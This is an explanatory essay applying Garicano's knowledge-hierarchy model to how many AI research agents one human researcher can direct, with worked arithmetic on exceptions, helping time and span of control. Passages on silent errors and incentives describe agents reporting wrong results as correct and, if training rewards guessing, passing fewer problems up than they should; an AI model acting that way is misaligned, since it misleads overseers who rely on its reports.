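# Knowledge hierarchies and the number of AI agents one researcher can direct

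## Why a researcher's time limits a team of AI agents

Economists use the term knowledge hierarchy for an organization in which workers solve the common problems and pass the rest up to people who know more. At a telephone help desk, for example, front-line staff answer routine questions and pass the few they cannot answer to an engineer. This saves the engineer's time, which is expensive, but one engineer can still serve only as many front-line staff as her hours allow.

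AI agents can now fill the lower level of such a hierarchy. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes an agent, which receives a goal and works out its own steps using tools and a memory of what it has done, from an ordinary program, which runs instructions that someone wrote in advance. If the workers are AI research agents and the expert is a human researcher, how many agents can one person direct, and what sets the limit?

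### What the agents do and what the researcher does

Suppose a team has built a language model with a new memory module and wants to know how much the module contributes. The usual method is an ablation study, in which the team removes the module, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and sees how far the score drops. An AI research agent can do most of this work. It edits the code to remove the module, launches the training run, analyses the test scores and drafts a conclusion. The researcher sets the goal, answers questions as they come up, judges whether the conclusion follows from the scores, and decides what to try next.

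Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, on the model of the database that American economists use to describe occupations. The tasks fall into six stages, which Envisioning, a website that summarises the scheme, lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI, a research organization, scores each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. So even a task that AI leads takes some of a person's time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

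Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour. Writing the code and running the experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power, while people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. Some evidence on judgment comes from 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model did the judging, so neither figure is very firm, but the gap suggests that agents can often improve on a researcher's poor decisions but seldom on good ones.

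METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Why human time is the scarce part

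Anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of an agent, but cheaper computing doesn't give the researcher directing them more working hours. In one project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Another 800 agent-hours would cost roughly another $18,000, while training another researcher who can choose such a problem and write such a rubric takes years.

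Anthropic explains this limit with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up come to set the overall pace. This has already happened at the company, where human code review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code. Foster describes the general problem as how to allocate attention, since a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds.

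Computing power could still be a tighter limit than the researcher's time. Anthropic acknowledges that chips or electricity may hold back progress, and an ablation study needs processors for the training runs as well as for the agent. Where there is enough computing power, though, the number of agents per person is an ordinary economic question of how to spread a scarce input, the researcher's time, over a plentiful one, the agents.

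### The basic terms

*Span of control* is the number of workers, human or AI, that one supervisor directs. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term from management research and ask how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the kind of work and on how much reliability matters relative to cost.

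The number of agents a researcher can direct also depends on how often they need the researcher's help. In the ablation study, suppose the agent removes the memory module and the training run collapses. The module may have been essential, or the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may have suited only the old design. The agent cannot tell which, so it sends the problem to the researcher. A problem that a worker or agent cannot solve and passes up the hierarchy is called an *exception*.

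*Helping time* (h) is the time the expert spends on one exception. Here it covers reading the log, finding the likely cause and writing an instruction. The *exception share* (a) is the fraction of tasks that an agent passes up to the expert, and the *task rate* (k) is the number of tasks one agent attempts per hour while it is working. A *solver* is a person or AI system that handles exceptions and does no routine production. The researcher is a solver if she spends her day answering agents and runs no experiments herself.

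Tasks that raise no exception may take her time too. *Checking time* (v) is the time a human spends checking one task that an agent reports as done. It depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call the task's verifiability. They note that software can check a formal mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trustworthy agent or expensive human oversight. An ablation study is somewhere in between, because its score is easy to read but doesn't show whether the comparison was fair.

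Suppose the agent turns the module off in a settings file that the training code never reads. Both runs then train the same model, the scores match, and the agent reports that the module contributes nothing. This is a *silent error*, a wrong result that the agent reports as correct. A task beyond the agent's ability can lead to either a silent error or an exception, depending on whether the agent detects the problem. Foster treats the decision to pass a problem up as a trade-off between the burden of an interruption and the risk of acting alone. An agent that interrupts less may have become more capable or may just be guessing more, so a fall in the exception share is an improvement only if silent errors do not rise.

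### A running case

The running case is a hypothetical researcher with a team of identical agents. Each agent attempts one task every two hours and passes 40% of its tasks up to her as exceptions. Each exception takes half an hour of her time.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Task rate | k | 0.5 tasks per hour of agent work |
| Exception share | a | 0.4 |
| Helping time | h | 0.5 hours per exception |
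| Researcher's time per task, on average | a × h | 0.2 hours (12 minutes) |
| Researcher's time per hour of agent work | k × a × h | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |

These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any particular laboratory. The half hour of helping time is a guess, but two of the others are close to what Anthropic reports. Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions that succeeded without correction rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The share that failed or needed correction therefore fell from 74% to 24%, and the exception share of 40% lies between the two. The comparison is loose because a Claude model scored the sessions, and because a session can fail without the agent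 asking for help.

### Three ways to count

People who compare teams of agents often confuse different counts. *Concurrent agents* are agents running at the same moment, whether or not anyone is directing them. A laboratory can get this count from its own systems. Anthropic had about 30,000 on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. The count may include idle agents because, as Foster points out, an agent can be "running" while it only keeps its state and waits for an opportunity to act.

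A person's span of control, the number of agents she directs, is harder to observe. Dividing the number of concurrent agents by the number of staff does not measure it, because some agents take their tasks from other agents and some may finish work that nobody reads.

Of the three, a research group presumably cares about correct results per hour of human time, which is the hardest to measure because somebody has to determine which results are correct. The volume of output is a poor substitute. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

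The running case shows how much these counts can differ. Out of ten tasks, four take half an hour each of the researcher's time and six take none, for an average of 12 minutes a task. An hour of her time yields five correct results if her answers are right and there are no silent errors. Ten agents at work fill that hour, at six minutes each.

If she starts twenty agents, they would send her four exceptions an hour at full speed, but she can answer only two. Soon about ten agents are working and the rest are waiting for answers, so the team still produces five results an hour. If she starts forty, about ten are working and thirty are waiting. She has four times as many concurrent agents as when she had ten, but still gets five results an hour. To increase that number, she would have to answer faster or the agents would have to need her less often.

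This arithmetic assumes that an agent with a question stops work until it gets an answer. Agents could instead set the hard task aside and start another. Forty agents working that way would attempt twenty tasks an hour and finish twelve unaided. The researcher would help them finish two more, and the number of unanswered questions would grow by six every hour. The extra finished tasks are a gain if the easy ones are worth having by themselves. In an ablation study they may not be, since the run that collapsed could be the one that mattered. The gain also shrinks once she has to check the agents' reports, because then the easy tasks take her time too. The running example also leaves out the time she needs to set goals and think, so a real researcher could give these agents less than the full hour.

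### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show what follows from given values of a, h and k, including whether the best span rises or falls as agents improve. Their assumptions are easy to inspect, but the values themselves must come from elsewhere.

Experiments in which one person supervises several robots come closer to measuring this limit. They estimate *fan-out*, the number of machines one operator can keep usefully busy. The experimenter controls the setting and can see when the operator falls behind. But steering a robot around an obstacle is a shorter and simpler task than diagnosing a failed training run, so the results may not apply to directing AI agents. Data on managers and research groups cover real work over long periods, but with little control over the conditions. They also concern human subordinates, who learn on the job and can help one another in ways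 that may not carry over to agents.

Randomized trials are the best guide to whether AI causes a change in output. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts one that METR ran in the spring of 2025, with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers believed that the tools had made them 20% more productive, but the trial measured a 19% slowdown. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment of their own productivity is still instructive. In a February 2026 update on its newer trials, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Such trials miss the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably also the heaviest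 users, who are the most likely to run several agents at once.

Usage records avoid this problem of refusal, and they are very large. One analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from about 235,000 people. Such records show what people ask for and how often they step in, but not what the same people would have achieved otherwise, and they are an uncertain guide to whether a result was right. They also lean towards software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of agents' tool actions through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

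The laboratories' surveys of their own staff deserve the least weight, even though the respondents are the people whose span is in question. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and respondents' poor calibration. By the autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. The company's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The two figures could differ even if both were accurate, because the first describes how much a person gets done and the second how fast a whole company's models improve. According to Infobae's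 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort.

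## Garicano's model of routine work and exceptions

In the running case, ten agents take up the researcher's whole hour because they pass 40% of their tasks up to the researcher. A real organization chooses that figure, at least in part, because workers with more training ask fewer questions. The economist Garicano built the standard model of that choice in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). It covers how much workers should learn, who should answer their questions and how many workers each expert can serve.

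### Problems, learning and help

Production in the model takes time and knowledge. A worker draws one problem per unit of time and produces one unit of output if she or someone she asks can solve it. The model arranges problems along a line from the most common to the rarest. For an agent that runs ablation studies, a wrong file path might be near the start of the line, a training run that collapses because of its learning rate further along, and test questions leaked into the training data further still.

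Learning costs c per unit of length everywhere on the line, so a rare problem costs as much to learn as a common one. A worker with nobody to ask should therefore learn the most common problems first and stop when the next one is too rare to be worth the cost. If f(x) is the frequency of problems at position x, she stops where f(x) = c.

If she can get help, she can stop sooner. The person she asks spends time h helping her. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the models that followed, sets out what the theory assumes about h. Only the helper loses this time, and she loses it even when she doesn't know the answer, because she still has to find out whether she does. Helping with a task takes less time than doing it, so h is less than 1 when the unit of time is the time one task takes. In the running case, a task takes two hours and an exception half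 an hour, so h is 0.25.

The worker also knows only that she can't solve her problem, and has no easy way to tell who can. If every problem came with an accurate label, she could send it straight to the right specialist and nobody would need a chain of command. Without labels, every question to the wrong person wastes h. An agent that can report only that a training run collapsed has the same difficulty, because the problem might need the researcher, the engineer who maintains the processors or whoever prepared the data.

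### Why the best organization is a pyramid

Under these assumptions, people in the best organization specialize in either production or problem solving, the layers' knowledge does not overlap, exceptions go upward, and each layer is smaller than the one below. The proof works by finding a change that improves any organization lacking one of these features.

Specialization is efficient because producing and helping require different knowledge. Producers meet every kind of problem, but mostly common ones, while helpers meet only the problems that someone else has failed to solve. Someone who does both jobs has to learn for both, but uses each kind of knowledge only part of the time. Two specialists can cover the same hours while each learns only what her own job requires, so combining the jobs can at best work as well as specializing. Producers should also all learn the same things, since they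 face the same mix of problems and learning is equally difficult for each of them.

Overlap in knowledge between the layers is wasteful. If all the agents can fix a wrong file path, the researcher never receives a question about one, and the organization would solve just as many problems if she hadn't put effort into learning to fix it.

Putting the common problems at the bottom reduces the number of questions sent up without giving anyone more to learn. Suppose that 10 tasks in every 100 run into a memory error and 2 run into a fault in the random-number seed. If the workers have learned about seeds and the solver has learned about memory, the workers send up 10 questions per 100 tasks. If they swap what they know, each side has as much to learn as before and together they still solve all 12 problems, but the workers send up only 2 questions. The same swap improves any organization in which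 a lower layer knows how to solve a rarer problem than the layer above it does.

The organization is a pyramid because each layer needs fewer hours of work than the one below it. If the workers solve a share z of their problems, they need h(1 − z) solvers per worker, which is less than one because h and 1 − z are both less than one. The next layer needs even fewer people, because it receives only the questions that the first layer of solvers couldn't answer, and each takes the same time h.

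Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *The Knowledge Economy at the Turn of the Twentieth Century*, say the purpose of such a hierarchy is to protect the most knowledgeable people from easy questions. If workers took every problem they could not solve straight to the top expert, she would spend h on each one, including those that someone with less training could have solved.

### The exponential case

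How much each layer should learn depends on how quickly problems become rarer along the line. The model has an exact solution when problems follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of problems within a distance x of the start is 1 − e^(−λx). The parameter λ (lambda) measures how predictable the work is. When λ is higher, common problems make up more of the work, so a worker can handle a given share of it with less study.

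An exponential distribution has a convenient property. Whatever stretch of the line a layer has learned, the problems beyond it thin out at the same rate as before. Every layer of solvers therefore faces the same choice, only with fewer questions than the layer below. Suppose too that the organization can add layers without limit and employ fractions of a person. The span of control s is then the same at every level, and two short formulas describe the whole organization:

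s = λ/c − ln h

share of problems that workers solve = 1 − 1/(h·s)

To see where these come from, let the workers learn a slightly longer stretch of the line, of length d, and let the solvers just above them drop it. For each solver, s workers now pay an extra c·d, while the solver saves c·d. She also receives fewer questions, by a fraction λ·d, which saves the same fraction of her time and of the cost of training her. Write w for the value of one person's time and x for the length of the stretch that each solver learns. In the best organization the costs and savings balance:

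c(s − 1) = λ(w + c·x)

*Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) solves a version of the model by dynamic programming and arrives at the same rule, which is that each layer learns until acquiring one more piece of knowledge costs as much as passing the problem on.

A solver who has learned a stretch x leaves a share e^(−λx) of her questions unanswered, so the layer above is smaller by that factor and s = e^(λx). If workers pass up a share u of their problems, a solver with s workers spends h·u·s of her time on them, which fills her time when u = 1/(h·s). The wage w equals the organization's output per head after subtracting the cost of everyone's learning. Substituting these three relations into the balance condition gives s = λ/c − ln h.

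The share u cannot be more than 1, so the formulas hold only when h·s is above 1. When h·s is 1 or less, the workers learn nothing and pass every problem upward.

If λ/c = 10, learning the most common problems brings in ten times what it costs. If h = 0.2, giving an answer takes a fifth as long as doing a task. The natural logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.6, so the span s is 10 + 1.6 = 11.6. Then h·s is 2.32, and workers solve about 57% of their problems and pass up 43%. The first layer of solvers answers 91% of the problems it receives, so less than 4% of all problems go higher. An organization with 1,000 workers would have about 86 solvers directly above them, 7 above those, and a fraction of one person above that.

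A lone worker facing the same problems would learn enough to solve 90% of them. After deducting the output used for learning, she would have 0.67 units left per unit of time. The hierarchy nets 0.82 units per person because its workers learn just over a third as much as she does and can still get an answer to almost any problem.

### Cheaper learning and cheaper help

Halving either c or h makes the organization more productive and widens the span, but the two changes have opposite effects on how much workers decide for themselves.

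| | λ/c | h | Span s | Share workers solve | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 57% | 0.82 |
| Learning costs half as much | 20 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 77% | 0.88 |
| Help takes half as long | 10 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 19% | 0.88 |
| Work is half as predictable | 5 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 24% | 0.74 |

When learning becomes easier, workers learn more, make more of the decisions themselves, and refer 23% of their problems to a solver instead of 43%. Each answer takes as long as before, but each worker needs fewer of them, so one solver can serve nearly twice as many workers.

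When the time a solver needs to answer each question halves, she can answer twice as many. Her span would double to about 23 workers if they kept asking at the same rate. But quicker help gives workers less reason to learn, and in the best organization they pass 81% of their problems up to her. She then answers nearly twice as many questions per worker, so her span grows by less than one worker and more of the decisions move up to her. If the helping time h falls below about 0.08, the workers learn nothing.

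So the span alone is a poor guide to how an organization works. In the table, organizations with spans of 21.6 and 12.3 have the same net output per head. A span of about 12 can occur when workers solve most of their problems or when they solve fewer than one in five.

Some technologies, such as searchable databases, make knowledge easier to acquire, while others, such as the telegraph, make it easier to ask for help. In the 2006 paper, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg give the example of the Erie railroad in the United States, where hourly telegraph reports of train locations allowed salaried managers to direct the trains from a distance. By 1850 large railroads employed 40 to 60 such managers. According to the 2014 survey, easier communication increases the number of layers in a hierarchy, while easier learning reduces it, because a hierarchy limits how much people need to learn and this matters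 less when learning is easy.

Tools for research agents divide similarly. A searchable record of past failures would lower c, because agents could find remedies themselves. A summary of a failed run that the researcher can understand at a glance would lower h. In the running case the agents' ability is fixed, so halving her helping time to a quarter of an hour doubles the number of agents she can direct, from ten to twenty. Much of that gain could disappear if she then switched to cheaper agents that ask more often, or gave the same agents harder tasks. Garicano's result describes the organization after it has made such adjustments.

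### Less predictable work

Lower predictability narrows the span. Halving λ with everything else unchanged reduces the span from 11.6 to 6.6, and workers then solve only 24% of their problems. Doubling the cost of learning, c, would have the same effect on both figures because only the ratio of c to λ matters in the exponential case, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note in their survey.

When work is half as predictable, workers learn to handle a range of problems about a third narrower than before, because fewer problems come up often enough to be worth learning. Solvers learn a range about 50% wider, because there are now more rare problems and each solver can use rare knowledge to answer questions from several workers. The organization needs about 18 solvers for every 100 workers, up from 9. With h at 0.2, workers learn nothing once λ/c drops below about 3.4.

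This result is discouraging for research. An ablation study in a codebase the group has used for years is fairly predictable, and testing a new kind of architecture is much less so. A researcher who moves from the ablation study to the new architecture should expect to direct fewer of the same agents, even if she answers each question just as fast.

### When there is only one person at the top

The formula works with a fraction of a person at the top, but allowing one removes the limit that matters for a single researcher. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg observe in the survey that without a whole-number constraint, a corner shop would use a few minutes of the same organization that runs Walmart. Later versions of the model therefore require exactly one person at the top.

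As a firm grows, its workers' questions take up more of the top person's time. A firm that expands a little has to train its workers better so that they ask fewer questions. If it expands a great deal, training everyone becomes too expensive, and the firm does better to add a layer of experts between the workers and the top. Everyone in the existing layers can then know less than before, a prediction that data on French firms support.

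A researcher who directs agents is the one person at the top of the hierarchy. When she has as many agents as she can handle, she can therefore make room for more by answering questions faster, using agents that ask fewer questions, or putting somebody between herself and the agents.

### The two-layer formula

The simplest case has one layer of workers and one expert, as the running case does. Suppose she has n workers and each attempts one problem per unit of time. If a worker solves a share z, the team sends her n(1 − z) questions. Each takes her h, so the questions take n(1 − z)h of her time altogether. She has one unit of time, and her team is as large as it can be when the questions fill it:

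n·h·(1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1/(h(1 − z))

In the running case, z is 0.6 and h is 0.25, so the formula gives 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10 agents, the same number as before. Since the exception share a is 1 − z, the formula written in hours and tasks is n = 1/(k·a·h).

This formula is only a count of the expert's time. It doesn't depend on the exponential distribution or on z being chosen well, so it is the easiest part of the theory to reuse in later work. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), for instance, uses the same formula to describe a firm before it adopts AI.

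Each additional percentage point of tasks that workers solve increases the span by more than the last. With h at 0.25, raising the share they solve from 60% to 70% increases the span from 10 to 13, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the span from 20 to 40, because halving the share left unsolved doubles the span. Small errors in estimating the share solved therefore matter more when it is high. If an agent is thought to solve 95% of its tasks, the formula gives a span of 80, but if the true figure is 93%, the span is only 57.

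In the formula, the number of workers an expert can direct depends on what the workers know and how fast she answers, not on how often her answers are right. Her knowledge affects the team's output. If she and the workers can together solve a share q of all problems, the team produces n·q. In the running case, a researcher with a q of 1 gets five correct results an hour and one with a q of 0.9 gets four and a half. If both have agents that solve 80% of tasks, each can direct twenty, and they get ten and nine correct results an hour, which doubles the gap from half a result to one. Better agents are therefore worth more to a better researcher, and in this theory the most knowledgeable experts end up with the most knowledgeable workers.

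A full team isn't always worth having. Let q be the share of all problems that the expert could solve by herself, and suppose she can solve everything her workers can. If everyone works alone, n workers and the expert produce n·z + q. As a team they produce n·q. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show in the 2006 paper that the team produces more only if

h < (q − z) / (q(1 − z))

If the researcher can solve every problem, the right-hand side is 1, well above her helping time of 0.25, so she and her agents produce more as a team than they would separately. If she can solve only 65% of problems and her agents can solve 60%, the right-hand side is 0.19, which is below her helping time. She could still answer enough questions to keep ten agents busy, but she would add more by leaving them alone and running experiments herself, provided she works as fast as one agent.

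### Assumptions that matter for AI agents

The model assumes that a worker who cannot solve a problem produces nothing, notices this and asks for help. AI agents also make errors they don't notice, and the formula counts these as solved tasks. Suppose the agents in the running case still cannot solve 40% of their tasks but notice only three quarters of their failures. The exception share falls to 30% and the span rises from 10 to 13, although the agents are no better at the work. The researcher now gets six correct results an hour instead of five, but every hour and a half also gets a wrong one that looks just like the rest.

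In the model, no problem comes up twice, so a worker learns nothing from the answer she receives. In practice, an agent that has asked why a run collapsed can save the answer for itself and every other agent on the team. If half of the exceptions in the running example repeated earlier ones, and the agents could reliably look up the old answers, the exception share would fall to 20% and the span would double to 20. Because the model leaves out this reuse of answers, it probably understates how many agents a researcher can direct.

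Each worker in Garicano's model also incurs a separate cost of c for every unit of knowledge they learn. This is reasonable for people, but identical copies of an AI model can share the result of one training run, so the cost of teaching them need not rise with their number. This greatly weakens the trade-off that makes Garicano's workers stop learning so early.

The formulas use averages and assume that the expert's time is exactly full, as if questions arrived at even intervals and each took the same time to answer. Real questions arrive in bunches, so an expert with no slack will sometimes have several workers waiting, and she can't recover the time she spent idle when nobody was asking. More layers can also add delay. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) examines the trade-off between having unskilled workers handle most tasks cheaply and delaying the hard ones, which have to pass through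 several layers to reach somebody who can do them. An organization that counts only the hours of work will therefore tend to overload its experts.

*Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) adds to Garicano's model the option of screening, which means identifying a problem without solving it. When screening is as hard as solving, Garicano's hierarchy is still the best organization. When screening is easy, workers send each problem they can identify directly to the person who can solve it, and send only those they cannot identify to the top. An agent that could recognize a hardware fault but not repair it would send the fault to the engineer instead of the researcher.

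The two-layer version ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale, so the expert can solve everything her workers can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) points out that the workers therefore screen out only problems the expert could have solved, and the ones that reach her are harder than average. If a researcher can solve 90% of all tasks and her agents can solve 60%, the agents pass her 40 of every 100 tasks, and she can solve only 30 of those, or 75%. If agents and people are good at different things, the exceptions might be problems she finds easy.

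The model also leaves out incentives. Workers in it ask for help when they should, and nobody has to monitor them. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies a different kind of hierarchy, in which some tasks are easier to monitor than others and workers' pay depends on reports from the people above them. AI agents aren't paid, but their training can reward them for finishing tasks. If it rewards a guess as much as a correct answer, they may pass fewer problems up the hierarchy than they should.

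## AI agents as workers and as solvers

In Garicano's model, an organization chooses how much its workers learn. A laboratory that rents an AI model has less choice, because the developer has already trained it and every copy knows the same things. Ide and Talamàs rebuilt the theory around this difference in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025). They work out who would do the routine work and who would answer the questions if firms could use AI for either.

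### Computing power as a supply of workers

People in the model differ in how much they know, and someone with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems. Before AI arrives, the least knowledgeable people become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers, with the best solvers directing the best workers as in the earlier models.

One unit of computing power runs one AI agent, which can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is enough computing power to run more agents than people could supervise, and that there are more worthwhile projects than people and agents together could attempt. Human time therefore limits how many agents work with a person, and the remaining agents work alone.

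A firm can now consist of a person alone, an agent alone, human workers under a human solver, human workers under an AI solver, or AI workers under a human solver. In the last case, one person directs 1/(h(1 − z)) agents, the same formula as for human workers.

Because some agents always work alone, the rent for an agent equals what it would produce alone. A human solver keeps whatever her team produces beyond that rent, so her earnings measure what she adds to the agents' unaided work. If she can solve a share q of all problems, she earns

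(q − z) / (h(1 − z))

With h in hours, this gives results per hour of her time. The table applies it to the running case as the agents improve.

| Share agents solve alone | Span | Team's results per hour, if the researcher can solve everything | Results the agents would get alone | What she adds | What she adds if she can solve only 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
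| 90% | 40 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who can solve every problem answers two exceptions an hour however good the agents are, so she adds two results an hour whether she directs ten agents or forty. A researcher who can solve 90% of problems adds less as the agents improve, and nothing once they match her. So a growing span doesn't mean a researcher is contributing more. But the table counts all tasks equally, and the exceptions may be the tasks that matter most.

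### Who gains from basic and advanced agents

Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as people who were solvers. In their worked example, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and answering a question takes half as long as doing a task. The spans and the shares of solvers below follow from their formulas.

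| | Before AI | Basic agents, which solve 42.5% | Advanced agents, which solve 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who work as solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% |
| Span of the most knowledgeable person | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Earnings of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2 | 2 |
| People who gain | – | Those who can solve more than 48% | Those who can solve less than 63% or more than 95% |

Basic agents do routine work cheaply, which increases the demand for solvers. The best solvers leave their human teams to direct agents, and the more knowledgeable human workers become solvers to replace them. The people who remain workers are worse off because they compete with the agents and now have to take their questions to less knowledgeable solvers.

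Advanced agents help the least knowledgeable people, who can now get cheap answers from AI, and the most knowledgeable, who use agents as workers. People in between lose out, since many of them earned their living by answering questions that agents can now answer. The weakest solvers go back to routine work.

The most knowledgeable person gains in both cases. Basic agents cut her span by more than half because they ask more questions than the human workers she used to direct, who could solve up to 76% of problems. She still gains because she pays agents only what they could produce alone, whereas before AI she had to pay workers more than they could have produced alone. Her gain disappears if AI can solve every problem, because then she has nothing to add.

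Whether a model counts as basic or advanced depends on the people around it. Ide and Talamàs note that the same AI could be basic in a rich economy and advanced in a developing one. The same seems to apply to research groups. An agent that does only routine work for a leading laboratory might answer the hardest questions in a small group that is new to the field.

### AI that can only advise

Ide and Talamàs call AI systems non-autonomous if they can answer questions but cannot carry out a project. These systems produce nothing by themselves, so their advice is free when computing power is plentiful. The least knowledgeable people gain the most, because the AI helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete for their work. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would with autonomous AI, which could do routine work for them. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI,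 because some computing power goes unused.

A researcher who asks a chatbot coding questions is using it as a solver. She still does every task herself, so the number of agents she can direct doesn't matter.

The distinction may explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists several experiments in which AI assistants helped the least experienced most, including one in which 4,867 software developers completed about 26% more tasks. Ide and Talamàs point out that such experiments tested AI as an adviser, and contrast them with data on job postings. After the release of ChatGPT, postings fell for low-level office work and rose for executives, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. The theory fits both patterns, but the postings are weak evidence for it because many other things affected hiring in those years.

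### How fast the agents work

In the model, a task takes one unit of time whether a person or an AI agent attempts it, but real agents don't work at human speed. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI models process information and produce output 10 to 100 times faster than people. An agent that works faster also runs into problems faster, so it takes up more of the researcher's time.

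The two-layer formula in hours allows for this through the task rate k:

N = 1/(k·a·h)

If the agents in the running case improve so that they pass only 10% of their tasks up to the researcher, she can direct 40 of them instead of 10. If they instead become twice as fast but still pass up the same share of tasks, she can direct only 5. Those five attempt as many tasks as the ten slower agents did, so she still gets five results an hour.

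N agents attempt N·k tasks an hour, so the number of tasks settled per hour of human time is N·k = 1/(a·h). A task is settled when either the agent or the researcher has solved it. This measure is steadier than the number of agents because it does not depend on the agents' speed.

| | k | a | h | Agents per researcher | Tasks settled per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
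| Fewer exceptions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Twice the speed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fewer exceptions and twice the speed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten times the speed | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

A single agent that works ten times as fast takes up the researcher's whole hour. She gets as many results as a colleague directing ten slow agents, though someone who counted only their agents would conclude that she was doing much less.

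An agent that fast finishes a task in 12 minutes, less than half the time the researcher needs to answer an exception. The original theory rules this out by assuming that helping takes less time than doing, since otherwise an expert might as well do the task herself. But whether helping is worth the researcher's time depends on how long the task would take her, not the agent. If an ablation study would take her a full day, it is still worth spending half an hour to answer a question about it.

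A faster language model also doesn't speed up everything an agent does. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes, with 100 spent on training runs and 20 on the agent's own work. If the agent's work becomes ten times as fast, the task still takes 102 minutes, and the span falls only from 10 to 8.5.

### Harder assignments

The number of agents rises from 10 to 40 only if exceptions still take half an hour each after the agents improve. Better agents will probably learn to solve the easiest exceptions first, leaving the researcher with the slow ones. Suppose that 30 of the 40 exceptions in every 100 tasks take her 20 minutes each and the other 10 take an hour, for an average of half an hour. If the new agents can solve all of the 20-minute problems, exceptions fall to 10% of tasks, but the average time she spends on each one doubles to an hour. She can then direct 20 agents instead of 40 and settle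 10 tasks an hour instead of 20.

She may also give the better agents harder work. If they pass 20% of the harder tasks up to her and each exception takes an hour, a × h is again 0.2, as in the running case. She can then direct ten agents and settle five tasks an hour, so the harder work cancels the whole gain from having better agents. If the agents pass up 40%, she can direct only five of them and settle two and a half tasks an hour. If the harder tasks also take each agent twice as long, she can direct ten agents again, but still settles only two and a half tasks an hour.

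This can be the right choice. With the better agents, she can settle ten of the old tasks an hour, or five harder ones if the agents refer 20% of those to her. The harder tasks are better if each is worth more than two of the old ones. In general, she should choose the work with the highest ratio of value per task to a × h.

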